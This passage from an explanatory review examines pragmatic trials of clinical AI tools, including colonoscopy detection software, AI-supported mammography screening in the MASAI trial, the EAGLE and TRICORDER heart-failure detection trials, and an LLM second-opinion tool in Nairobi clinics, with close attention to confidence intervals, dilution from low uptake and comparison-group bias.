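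But all the endoscopists went through the phases in the same order, and the less experienced ones started the second phase many months further into their careers, so ordinary learning could have contributed. The less experienced endoscopists also found more polyps than their senior colleagues even without the device, so experience was a poor proxy for skill. The VA trial, with 816 endoscopists, is better evidence on this question. Detection improved by similar amounts regardless of an endoscopist's starting rate or years of experience. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, the VA used these results and a user survey when deciding to buy the devices for all its facilities.

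Ladabaum and colleagues suspected that the results of earlier trials were inflated because endoscopists knew they were being studied. Endoscopists can see the software's boxes, and those who know the hypothesis may inspect the bowel more carefully when the software is on. This may well explain part of the benefit in some trials. It is a weaker explanation for the VA's result, which came from existing records of colonoscopies done with no research staff in the room.

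Endoscopists who wait for a box to appear on the screen may search less actively or expose less of the bowel's lining, which would offset some of the software's benefit. In one experiment, endoscopists moved their eyes less when the software was on. Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*, surveyed the Stanford endoscopists and found no single explanation for the trial's negative result. Nearly half thought the device had helped them focus on exposing the lining. After seeing the results, those with the highest detection rates were more likely than the others to say that the device might have made endoscopists less careful about exposing it.

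The survey rules out the explanation that the endoscopists disliked the device. More than 80% were enthusiastic about AI in endoscopy before and after using the device, and 72% wanted to keep it. But only two endoscopists thought it had found a clinically meaningful number of polyps they had missed.

### Evidence of skill loss

Endoscopists who come to rely on detection software may get worse at finding polyps without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that had introduced such software in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The detection rate of the 19 endoscopists, who had each performed more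 than 2,000 colonoscopies, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

A six-point fall in adenoma detection in three months would be a remarkable loss of skill for endoscopists with an average of 27 years' experience. A change in the mix of patients is a plausible alternative explanation. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The study had no comparison centres without AI, so it is unclear whether detection would have fallen anyway.

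In the later period, the adenoma detection rate with the software on was 25.3%, which was also below the 28.4% recorded before the software was introduced. The Polish data are consistent with the later patients having fewer adenomas and the software helping a little, but also with the endoscopists having lost skill and the software only partly making up for the loss.

Budzyń and colleagues favor the explanation that exposure to AI may weaken endoscopists' performance without it. In most trials, the same endoscopists work with and without AI, so this effect could lower detection in the control arm and exaggerate the benefit of AI. This would be an unusual form of contamination, because it makes the control arm worse instead of better. In the VA trial, detection barely changed at the control facilities, which had not yet received the devices. The facilities with AI still did better, so weakened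 control arms can't account for the whole benefit.

In Norway, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change after they took the device away. Among experienced endoscopists, the rate was 28.3% before they had it and 27.2% after it was removed. The confidence interval still allows a fall to about 23%, and the two studies measured slightly different things. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so a temporary loss in Norway could have disappeared. A much better test would be the randomised crossover trial that Budzyń and colleagues call for, in which endoscopists work periods with and without AI in random order.

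### Whether more adenomas means fewer cancers

The adenoma detection rate is a proxy outcome, and these devices may raise it without preventing many cancers. An endoscopist who finds more adenomas than colleagues is probably more careful in general, and may also find more of the dangerous ones. Software that mostly helps find extra tiny adenomas could produce the same rate with much less benefit, since few of these become cancer.

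In three GI Genius trials that reported advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, the device did not detectably change how often they were found (risk ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.13). Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, found a significant gain in adenoma detection only among patients who had tested positive for blood in their stool. The gain came from very small adenomas, and under US guidelines it led to more frequent follow-up colonoscopies, which have costs and some risk.

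The VA study could not assess the detection of advanced adenomas because its data did not record them. Jason Dominitz, who led the study, points to other research in which the software found more advanced polyps, and expects that it may reduce cancers. The ACCEPT trial, from which the Polish data came, should provide better evidence. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* lists ACCEPT among the studies needed to show whether better detection reduces cancer and deaths.

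### Sorting breast scans between one reader and two

The MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden has a stronger outcome. Sweden invites most eligible women for a mammogram, a breast X-ray, every 18 to 24 months, and two radiologists normally read each one. Because radiologists are in short supply, the trial tested whether AI could reduce the number of readings without missing more cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,915 women to either AI-supported screening or the usual two readers, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

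The software scored each scan in the AI arm from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine, but it never made the final decision.

*ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes an earlier laboratory study in which AI raised radiologists' sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, from 83% to 86% with almost no change in reading time. This supports using AI as an additional aid, but such studies could not have tested what happens when a screening programme also removes a human reader.

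In MASAI, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%. The reading workload fell by 44%, and false alarms did not rise significantly. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, calls the trial a milestone.

### Testing whether AI is no worse

An ordinary trial tests whether a new method is better than the old one. If it finds no significant difference, the methods may be equally good or the trial may have been too small, as with several of the colonoscopy studies. A health service that wants to save radiologists' time instead needs to know whether the new method is acceptably close to the old one or better.

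A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method is worse than the existing one by more than an acceptable amount. Before seeing the results, the researchers choose a margin, the largest worsening they would accept in exchange for the new method's other advantages. They declare the method non-inferior only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies on the acceptable side of that margin.

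MASAI applied this test to interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not detect them and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 cases against 93.

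The ratio of the two interval cancer rates is 1.55 / 1.76 = 0.88. With so few cases, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.65 to 1.19, so the true effect could be anything from a third fewer interval cancers to almost a fifth more. AI would narrowly pass a non-inferiority test with a 20% margin, which allows a ratio of up to 1.20, but would fail with a 15% margin. MASAI needed more than 100,000 women because a trial a quarter of the size with the same rates would have had an interval of about 0.5 to 1.6 and could not have shown non-inferiority at either margin.

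ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. The trial doesn't establish this, because the confidence interval includes no reduction at all. Gommers and colleagues themselves said that the study was not powered to show superiority, though they thought the results suggested a benefit. The supported conclusion is that a programme can cut readings by 44% without a large increase in missed cancers, which is still a useful thing to know.

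### Harmless cancers

Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms in the woman's lifetime. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to surgery and other treatment that do her no good. Doctors usually can't tell which cancers are harmless, so judging screening by its detection rate means counting every additional cancer as a success.

Interval cancers are a stronger outcome because most of them are found through symptoms. If better screening reduces their number, it has caught cancers that would soon have affected patients. Interval cancers are still a proxy for deaths from breast cancer, which would take much longer to count.

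For every 1,000 women, AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers but led to only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. The other 1.2 must be cancers that either would have been found at a later screening or would never have caused harm. Later screening rounds can help show how many there were of each. If AI mostly finds cancers early, the AI arm should have fewer left to find next time, but if it mostly finds harmless ones, its total across rounds will stay higher than the control arm's.

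The expert panel took the more hopeful view because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The fact that most were invasive gives this view some support, since invasive cancers are generally more dangerous than those that have not grown into surrounding tissue. But a slow-growing, harmless cancer would also tend to be small and confined to the breast, so these features are not conclusive.

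MASAI's improvement in sensitivity doesn't settle it either. Sensitivity was 73.8% with standard reading and 6.7 points higher with AI. In a screening trial,

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

Sensitivity with AI is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5%. If AI had found the same number of additional cancers but prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the additional detections, whether or not those cancers would ever have caused harm.

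### The designs on PRECIS-2

The large trials were pragmatic in different ways, as these rough PRECIS-2 scores show. The table combines the two flexibility domains.

| Domain | COLO-DETECT | VA trial | MASAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 4: most adults due for a colonoscopy | 5: colonoscopies in ordinary care | 5: women eligible for screening |
| Recruitment | 3: staff approached patients and obtained written consent | 5: patients came for ordinary care | 5: women came for ordinary screening |
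| Setting | 5: 12 public hospitals | 5: 139 facilities | 3: one Swedish programme |
| Organisation | 3: training and a set number of practice procedures | 5: facilities received the device | 4: existing radiologists with new software |
| Flexibility | 2: device on throughout withdrawal | 5: endoscopists could leave it off | 2: the score set the number of readers |
| Follow-up | 3: questionnaires and a check after two to three weeks | 5: existing databases | 5: cancers diagnosed before the next round |
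| Primary outcome | 2: adenomas per procedure | 2: adenoma detection | 4: interval cancers |
| Primary analysis | 5: by assigned arm | 5: by facility, device on or off | 5: all but 19 women |

MASAI scored low for flexibility, but its fixed rule resembles routine use, because a screening programme that adopted the system would also set one rule for all its radiologists. COLO-DETECT's requirement to keep the device on is more artificial, because a hospital that buys the device may let its endoscopists decide whether to use it.

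MASAI tested a fixed software version, which limits how far its results apply to later products. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the MASAI version with a newer one on past Norwegian scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the old version. Among women who later had an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next, the share was about the same with both versions (44.5% with the new and 45.0% with the old).

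## Two tools for finding heart disease in general practice

A screening programme can run every scan through its software, but family doctors see people with every kind of complaint, so a tool for finding heart disease there must either run automatically or rely on doctors to use it on the right patients. Large cluster-randomised trials have tested one tool of each kind. EAGLE, in the United States, applied an algorithm to electrocardiograms that clinics had already taken, and diagnoses rose. TRICORDER, in the United Kingdom, gave doctors an AI stethoscope to use when they saw fit, and found no increase in diagnoses.

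Both trials were mainly about heart failure, in which the heart pumps too little blood for the body's needs. Doctors often describe how strongly the heart pumps by its ejection fraction, the percentage of the blood in its main chamber that each beat pushes out. They measure this with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. Heart failure is easy to miss early because its symptoms, such as tiredness, have many other causes. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, the protocol for the British trial, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025) estimated that 70% to 80% of new diagnoses in the UK come only after an emergency admission, although most of these patients had already seen a family doctor.

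### An algorithm that runs by itself

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A deep learning algorithm can use this recording to estimate how likely a patient is to have a low ejection fraction, which an ECG does not measure. In *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*, Yao, Rushlow and colleagues (2021) tested whether showing clinicians this estimate leads to more diagnoses. They randomly assigned 120 primary care teams (358 clinicians) at the Mayo Clinic, a large American health system, either to receive the algorithm's results or to carry on as usual. Over about eight months, 22,641 of the teams' adult patients without known heart failure had an ECG as part of ordinary care.

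When the algorithm flagged a patient in the intervention arm, the patient's primary care clinician got an email suggesting an echocardiogram. Clinicians who neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for declining got weekly reminders, according to the review *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* reports that the algorithm also analysed the ECGs in the control arm, but those clinicians never saw the results. The researchers could therefore compare flagged patients whose clinicians knew about the flag with those whose clinicians did not.

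Within 90 days, clinicians had diagnosed a low ejection fraction (50% or less) in 2.1% of patients in the intervention arm and 1.6% in the control arm. Mayo Clinic's *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice* describes this as five more diagnoses for every 1,000 patients. The odds ratio was 1.32 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.61, p = 0.007). The lower limit does not fit the other figures, which imply about 1.08 by a standard calculation, so the evidence for an increase is probably a little stronger than the printed interval suggests. Among the 6% of patients whom the algorithm flagged, clinicians diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 19.5% when they received the alerts and 14.5% when they did not.

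An increase of 5 percentage points among the 6% of patients who were flagged accounts for only about three of the five additional diagnoses per 1,000 patients. The rest came from patients for whom clinicians got no alert. Rounding and chance could explain this, but clinicians in the trial may also have become more watchful for weak hearts in general.

The 90-day window suits a tool meant for early detection. Clinicians may well have diagnosed some of the control patients a few months later, so part of the difference could be earlier diagnoses rather than additional ones. Earlier treatment is still the purpose of such a tool, but a study with longer follow-up might have found a smaller difference.

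A later trial in a Taiwanese hospital found a similar effect. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* randomly assigned 13,631 inpatients whose doctors were not heart specialists. Within 30 days, doctors diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 1.5% of patients when they saw the AI results and 1.1% when they did not (hazard ratio 1.50, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.03). They did not order more echocardiograms with the AI results. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, a review comparing the two trials, attributes the gain in Taiwan to more consultations with cardiologists, which led to better-chosen scans. It also notes that neither trial was designed to show that patients benefit, for example by staying out of hospital or living longer.

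There is less evidence from other American health systems. A trial of a similar algorithm at five sites, including Duke Health, enrolled 11,610 people between June 2024 and May 2025, according to BiotechHunter's *A Multicenter Pragmatic Implementation Study of ECG-AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Software*. The trial's registry status is now "terminated".

### What clinicians did with the alerts

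About half of the flagged patients in EAGLE's intervention arm (49.6%) had an echocardiogram, compared with 38.1% of flagged patients in the control arm. The alerts therefore changed the decision for roughly one flagged patient in nine. The other scans would have happened anyway, and half of the flagged patients had no scan despite the alert. Across all patients, 19.2% had an echocardiogram with the alerts and 18.2% without, a difference that was not statistically significant, so the tool did not overload the scanning departments.

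In *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, Barry, Zhu and colleagues (2022) asked 29 of the clinicians why they had or had not acted on the advice. The clinicians came from the five teams that had followed it most often and the five that had followed it least, and the interviewers did not know which group a team was in.

Many of the reasons for ignoring an alert were medical. One clinician got alerts about patients with known heart disease and began to disregard them after the first few. Another got an alert about a patient with end-stage liver failure, who had a more pressing problem than a weak heart. Clinicians also wanted guidance on whether to repeat an earlier scan, and some worried about ordering a test that could cost several thousand dollars and find nothing.

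Other reasons involved timing and responsibility. The email often arrived after the patient had left, and one clinician said following it up meant another half-hour phone call. The alert always went to the primary care clinician, even if the emergency department had ordered the ECG or the patient was already seeing a cardiologist. Some clinicians did not know whether they were supposed to act or tell a colleague who probably already knew.

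The high-adherence and low-adherence teams made much the same complaints, so the complaints don't explain why one group ordered more scans, and it is hard to say which problems mattered most. But with only ten teams, Barry and colleagues could easily have missed a real difference.

### A stethoscope that doctors had to pick up

The device in TRICORDER works as an ordinary stethoscope but also contains electrodes. When a doctor holds it against the chest for 15 seconds, it records heart sounds and a simple ECG and sends them to an app on the doctor's phone. Three algorithms then report whether the patient seems to have an ejection fraction of 40% or less, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke) or heart valve disease.

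Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) published the results under the same title as the protocol. Between October 2023 and May 2024, they randomly assigned 205 British general practices to get the device or to carry on without it. The 96 intervention practices had 701,933 patients on their lists, and the 109 control practices had 851,242. According to the protocol, each intervention practice would get devices for its consulting rooms, one training session and a guideline on what to do about a positive result. Doctors and nurses could then use the device on any patient they chose. The main outcome was the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in patients' records over 12 months.

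The rate in the intervention arm was 0.94 times that in the control arm (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The device also did not shift diagnoses from hospital admissions to the community, the other main aim. Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that diagnoses of atrial fibrillation and valve disease did not rise significantly either.

Clinicians did not use the device much. The 972 users made 12,725 examinations, an average of 13 each over the year, which covered at most 1.8% of the registered patients. Use was also uneven. Pillay's *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!* reports that five practices made 34% of all recordings, and that one of them made nearly a fifth. It also reports that nearly 40% of practices had stopped using the device by the twelfth month. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope detects three heart conditions in 15 seconds* reports that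 70% had stopped or used it only occasionally.

Clinicians most often complained that the device did not fit the way they already worked. It did not connect to the electronic health record, so they had to type in the results by hand, and they sometimes struggled to capture a clean signal. They ranked a connection to the record above payment as a way to increase use. In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Medcalf quotes Mihir Kelshiker, who also attributed the decline to the steps the device added to routine care.

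Yet clinicians used it more than the investigators had planned for. The investigators had assumed that each practice would have at least 60 suitable patients a year, but practices averaged 133 examinations, or about 92 without the five heaviest users. Under the protocol, an average below five recordings a month was a reason to step in, and the average over the year was 11 a month.

The plan was therefore optimistic. The investigators sized the trial to detect a rise from about 17 to 22 heart failure diagnoses per practice. With 60 patients examined, the device would have had to find five cases that doctors would otherwise have missed, or one in every 12 people examined. Even with 133 examinations, it would have had to find one in every 27.

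### How pragmatic the trials were

Two members of the EAGLE team rated their own trial on PRECIS-2 in *The promises and challenges of pragmatism*. They gave the ratings in words, with "very pragmatic" corresponding to 5, "rather pragmatic" to 4 and "equally pragmatic and explanatory" to 3. The TRICORDER scores are rough estimates based on its protocol and results.

| Domain | EAGLE, rated by its own team | TRICORDER, rough score |
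|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 5: few exclusions | 5: any patient a clinician chose to examine |
| Recruitment | 5: patients came for routine care | 4: practices volunteered after an invitation; patients did nothing |
| Setting | 4: 45 clinics, but only in one region | 5: 205 general practices |
| Organisation | 5: AI built into routine work | 4: free devices and a training session |
| Flexibility of delivery | 5: clinicians and patients decided what to do next | 5: clinicians decided when to use the device |
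| Flexibility of adherence | 4: reminders, but no compulsion | 5: no required level of use |
| Follow-up | 5: existing records | 5: existing records |
| Primary outcome | 3: matters mostly to clinicians | 3: a new diagnosis in the record |
| Primary analysis | 5: intention to treat, all data | 5: intention to treat |

The EAGLE team explained its middling score for the outcome by saying that patients might care more about hospital admissions or death, which would have taken much longer to study. Clinicians got weekly reminders until they responded, so the team's score for adherence seems slightly generous unless a health system would keep sending those reminders after the trial.

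The score for organisation is debatable for a different reason. Barry and colleagues found that security rules, regulation and technical obstacles kept the alerts out of the health record, so they came by email instead. Few clinicians opened the full report in the record. A health system that adopted the tool permanently would probably integrate it better, so in this respect the trial's conditions were harder than those of ordinary use.

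The two trials have almost the same scores but different results. The most important difference between them may have been whether the tool runs automatically or only when someone chooses to use it, and none of the nine domains covers this.

### An unexplained gap in the counts

According to Medcalf, clinicians made 1,342 new diagnoses of heart failure in the intervention arm and 1,984 in the control arm. Dividing by the number of registered patients gives 1.91 per 1,000 with the device and 2.33 without, a ratio of 0.82, compared with the published ratio of 0.94.

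Neither Medcalf's article nor the paper's abstract explains the gap. One possible reason is that the statistical model planned in the protocol treats each practice as a unit with its own underlying rate, so a few very large practices would influence the result less than they influence the raw total. The length of observation could also matter, because the published ratio compares diagnoses per year of observation, and the intervention practices may have contributed less time per patient. Age does not explain the gap, because Hinze gives the average age as 44.5 in the intervention arm and 43.5 in the control arm, so allowing for age would lower the ratio further.

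The stethoscope probably did not prevent doctors from diagnosing heart failure, since they used it on so few patients. A more plausible explanation for the raw figures is that the intervention practices would have had fewer diagnoses anyway. Randomising 205 practices balances the arms much less reliably than randomising 1.5 million patients would, and any imbalance that the statistical model failed to remove could hide a small benefit.

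### How low uptake dilutes an effect

The investigators also compared patients whom clinicians had examined with the device with similar patients in the control practices. Diagnoses of heart failure were 2.33 times as frequent among the examined patients (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 4.26), those of atrial fibrillation 3.45 times and those of valve disease 1.92 times. If the device caused these increases, its lack of effect across whole practices needs explaining. The usual explanation is dilution, meaning that clinicians used the device on too few patients to change the practice-wide results.

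Suppose that the patients whom clinicians examine would have supplied a share s of a practice's diagnoses without the device, and that the examination multiplies detection among them by r. The ratio for the whole practice is then

1 + s × (r − 1).

If s is 5% and r is 2.33, the ratio is 1 + 0.05 × 1.33, or about 1.07. For example, if practices would make 1,000 diagnoses without the device, 50 of them would be in the examined patients. The device would raise those 50 to about 117, and the total to about 1,067. Judging by the width of TRICORDER's confidence interval, a trial would need three to four times as many practices as TRICORDER had to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise this small.

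The choice of outcome probably diluted the effect further. The device looks for an ejection fraction of 40% or less, but the investigators counted every kind of heart failure, including those with a normal ejection fraction. This was reasonable because British practices often don't record which kind a patient has, but it meant that any increase in diagnoses of the one kind the device can detect would be a smaller percentage of the total.

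Dilution can hide a real benefit, but it fits TRICORDER's numbers less well than it first appears to. The expected ratio of 1.07 is above the upper limit of the trial's confidence interval, 1.02. If r were 2.33, a ratio of 1.02 or lower would mean that the examined patients would otherwise have received at most 1.5% of diagnoses. They made up almost 1.8% of registered patients, and they were older than average and more likely to have high blood pressure and kidney disease, all of which make heart failure more common. They would probably have received several times 1.5% of diagnoses.

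So the true benefit to the examined patients was probably much smaller than 2.33, unless the intervention practices would have made fewer diagnoses anyway. A figure near the bottom of the confidence interval would fit the whole-practice result, since with r at 1.28 and s at 5%, the ratio for the whole practice is 1.01.

### Why the examined patients are a poor comparison group

The 2.33 does not come from comparing the randomised arms. Clinicians chose whom to examine, and they probably used the device when a patient was breathless or had swollen ankles. Those symptoms make a diagnosis of heart failure more likely whether or not the device works. Digital Health reported that the researchers said clinicians should use it only on patients with symptoms of suspected heart problems, so even correct use would select a group with more heart disease than average.

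The investigators tried to correct for this by matching patients. They used the records to estimate how likely each patient was to be examined with the device, then paired examined patients with control patients who had a similar estimate. But they couldn't match patients on a doctor's suspicion if it wasn't in the records.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the device does nothing, and that in a given year doctors diagnose heart failure in 2% of patients whose hearts they are worried about and 0.5% of other patients. If doctors were worried about 80% of the examined patients but only 20% of their matched controls, the diagnosis rates would be 1.7% and 0.8%, and the device would appear to double detection.

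In *Waiting for the details* (StatsChat, 2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley points out two further weaknesses. The investigators could link only about half of the examined patients to the necessary records, so the comparison leaves out the rest. The control patients needed only to have had a face-to-face consultation, which might have been about a sore knee. A fairer control group would be patients whose doctors had listened to their hearts with an ordinary stethoscope.

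EAGLE's analysis of flagged patients avoids this problem. The algorithm sorted the ECGs in both arms by the same rule, so the flagged patients in the two arms differ only by chance. In TRICORDER, nobody knows which patients in the control practices would have been examined with the device if it had been available.

An English trial of screening for atrial fibrillation produced the same contrast as TRICORDER. In the trial, described in *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, Hill and colleagues used machine learning to identify high-risk patients and offered a diagnostic test to those in the intervention arm. Doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation or a related condition in 5.63% of the high-risk patients in that arm and 4.93% of those in the control arm, a difference that could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 1.15). Among those who had the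 test, the rate was 9.41%, which gives an odds ratio of 2.24 when they are compared with the whole control arm. But people who accept a heart test may have noticed palpitations, so some of that increase probably reflects differences between the patients rather than the effect of testing.

The more favourable analysis of TRICORDER reached the public first. Lumley writes that the investigators presented the comparison of examined patients at a conference in August 2025, after the trial had finished, and the BBC and the Guardian reported a success. The randomised result came first only in the full paper, published the following January. Eko Health, the manufacturer, still led its announcement, *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026), with the 2.3-fold increase.

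### Estimating the effect on actual users

There is a way to estimate the effect on people who actually use a tool without comparing them with people who don't. It starts from the randomised difference and scales it up:

effect among actual users = (difference in outcome between the arms) / (difference in uptake between the arms).

If only a tenth of a trial arm uses a tool, and the tool affects nobody else, its average effect on those users is ten times its average effect on the whole arm. Statisticians call the effect on users the complier average causal effect. The estimate comes from comparing whole arms, so the users' characteristics don't distort it.

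The flagged patients in EAGLE are an example, if having an echocardiogram counts as uptake. The alerts raised the share who had a scan by 11.5 percentage points and the share diagnosed with a low ejection fraction by 5.0 points, so about 43% of the patients who had a scan only because of the alert received the diagnosis (5.0 / 11.5). In the control arm, about 38% of the flagged patients who had a scan received it (14.5 / 38.1). The additional scans therefore seem to have led to a diagnosis about as often as the ones that clinicians ordered unprompted. The 43% figure is a rough estimate, because the confidence interval for the increase in diagnoses alone would allow anything from about 10% to almost 90%.

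The method assumes that assignment affects the outcome only through use. This assumption is reasonable for flagged patients in EAGLE, since clinicians normally need a scan to find a low ejection fraction. It is more doubtful in TRICORDER, where practices also got training and a summary of the heart failure guideline for the wall of each consulting room. These might lead a doctor to refer a patient without using the device. The investigators expected an effect like this and gave it as one reason for counting all types of heart failure.

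It also assumes that offering a tool discourages nobody from using it. This hardly matters in TRICORDER, because the control practices had no device. In EAGLE, the assumption would fail if some clinicians disliked the alerts so much that they didn't order scans they otherwise would have. Nothing in the focus groups suggests that this was common.

Low uptake makes the method nearly useless even when its assumptions hold. In TRICORDER, the difference in uptake was about 0.018, and dividing by 0.018 multiplies every chance error by 55. Going by the published ratio, the intervention practices would have made about 1,430 diagnoses without the device. The confidence interval runs from 14% fewer diagnoses than that to 2% more, or from 16 fewer to about two more per 1,000 examinations. Most of that range is implausible, since a 15-second examination is unlikely to prevent many diagnoses.

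Even a precise estimate would apply only to the patients whom clinicians chose to examine. If they chose the patients they were most worried about, using the device on everyone over 60 would find fewer cases per examination, and multiplying the estimate by the larger number of patients would exaggerate the benefit.

### Whether the tool or its introduction failed

Pillay argues that the technology worked in TRICORDER but its implementation failed. Dannii Dougherty of the National Heart Foundation of Australia makes a similar but more cautious argument in Hinze's article, saying that the result does not necessarily mean the technology failed, because many practices rarely used it or stopped using it. Patrik Bächtiger, one of the investigators, likewise told Medcalf that the algorithms performed well and that the benefit depended on whether clinicians could use the device easily in a busy clinic.

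Other studies give this view some support. *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection* reports that an AI stethoscope doubled the detection of pregnancy-related heart muscle disease in a randomised trial in Nigeria. It also describes a study of such a device in 2,960 American adults. When one patient had an ejection fraction of 40% or less and another did not, the algorithm gave the first a higher score 85% of the time. In a third study, which Hinze describes, an AI stethoscope had a sensitivity of 92.3% for valve disease, compared with 46.2% for an ordinary one. But there were only 13 cases, of which the AI stethoscope detected 12 and the ordinary one six. Trained study staff, not family doctors, used the AI device, and several authors had worked for its manufacturer.

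The evidence that the device worked in TRICORDER itself is much weaker. Pillay relies mainly on the 2.33, but clinicians' choice of patients could explain that figure, and the randomised result casts doubt on it. Florian Klinglmueller, commenting on Lumley's post, noted that the paper gives the device a sensitivity of only 20% to 40%, although he couldn't find how the investigators had established who had each disease. If that figure is right, the device missed most of the sick patients it examined. Digital Health adds that two-thirds of those it flagged for heart failure did not have it. That is tolerable for a cheap first test, but every false alarm leads to a blood test or a scan.

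The comparison with EAGLE is also less clear-cut than Pillay suggests. He writes that EAGLE's algorithm was part of the clinicians' workflow and had near-complete uptake, while TRICORDER's device was separate from the workflow. Uptake was complete in the sense that the algorithm read every ECG without anyone having to start it, and a later trial in Nairobi clinics ran an LLM automatically in the same way. But EAGLE's clinicians had to handle emails from outside the record, much as TRICORDER's clinicians had to retype results, and they ordered no scan for half of the flagged patients.

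The trials also differed in ways unrelated to workflow. EAGLE counted only patients who had an ECG, so the algorithm had examined everyone in its figures, while TRICORDER counted everyone on the practices' lists, including people who never saw a doctor that year. If EAGLE had counted all the patients of its 120 teams, its effect would have looked smaller too. Access to scans may also have mattered. Kelshiker and colleagues wrote in their protocol that only 10% of British patients with suspected heart failure complete the official diagnostic pathway on time, so some patients flagged by the stethoscope may still have been waiting when the trial ended.

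The argument about blame is less important for a health service deciding whether to buy the stethoscope, because awkward pairing with a phone, noisy recordings and results that someone has to retype are properties of the product as it was sold, and other practices would have run into them too. Mandrola (2026), in *This Week in Cardiology*, argues that such a device should be shown to work with busy doctors in ordinary practice. TRICORDER tested this and found that supplying this version of the device, with this amount of support, did not noticeably increase heart failure diagnoses. Digital Health nevertheless reported plans to introduce it in Wales, south London and Sussex.

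A developer deciding whether to build a better-integrated version needs a different trial. One option is to randomise patients when a doctor decides to listen to their heart. The device would record every patient, but doctors would see the algorithms' results only for those in the intervention arm, much as EAGLE concealed the results in its control arm. Everyone in the analysis would have had the examination, so low uptake could not dilute the effect, and the arms would be balanced in how strongly doctors suspected heart disease. Such a trial would be more explanatory than TRICORDER, but it could not show whether doctors would still be using the device a year later.

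## An LLM second opinion in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health, a social enterprise, runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. As with the stethoscope, clinicians often didn't use Penda's first AI tool. From February 2024, they could click a button in a patient's electronic record to get an LLM's comments on the visit. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* found that they did so in 21.7% of 258,106 visits over eight months, although use rose from 4% to 47% in that time. The researchers recommended looking for alternatives to a tool that comments only on request, because overconfident clinicians won't request comments.

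Penda rebuilt the tool, called AI Consult, so that it checks visits automatically. Two studies tested the new version in 2025. The first, run by Penda and OpenAI, covered about 40,000 visits and found that clinicians made fewer errors with the tool. The second, a cluster-randomised trial, tested whether patients benefited but did not show that they did.

### How the tool works

Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool checks the officer's work. Whenever the officer fills in a key part of the record (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model's instructions describe Penda's clinics, summarise treatment guidelines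 and give examples of serious and minor problems. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

Green shows a tick, and yellow shows a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red, for safety-critical problems, opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer can still reject the advice.

Penda first planned to run the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, officers had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to change them. Early versions also raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold. When many officers used the tool at once, replies came too slowly to act on, so engineers reworked the software until the average reply took under three seconds.

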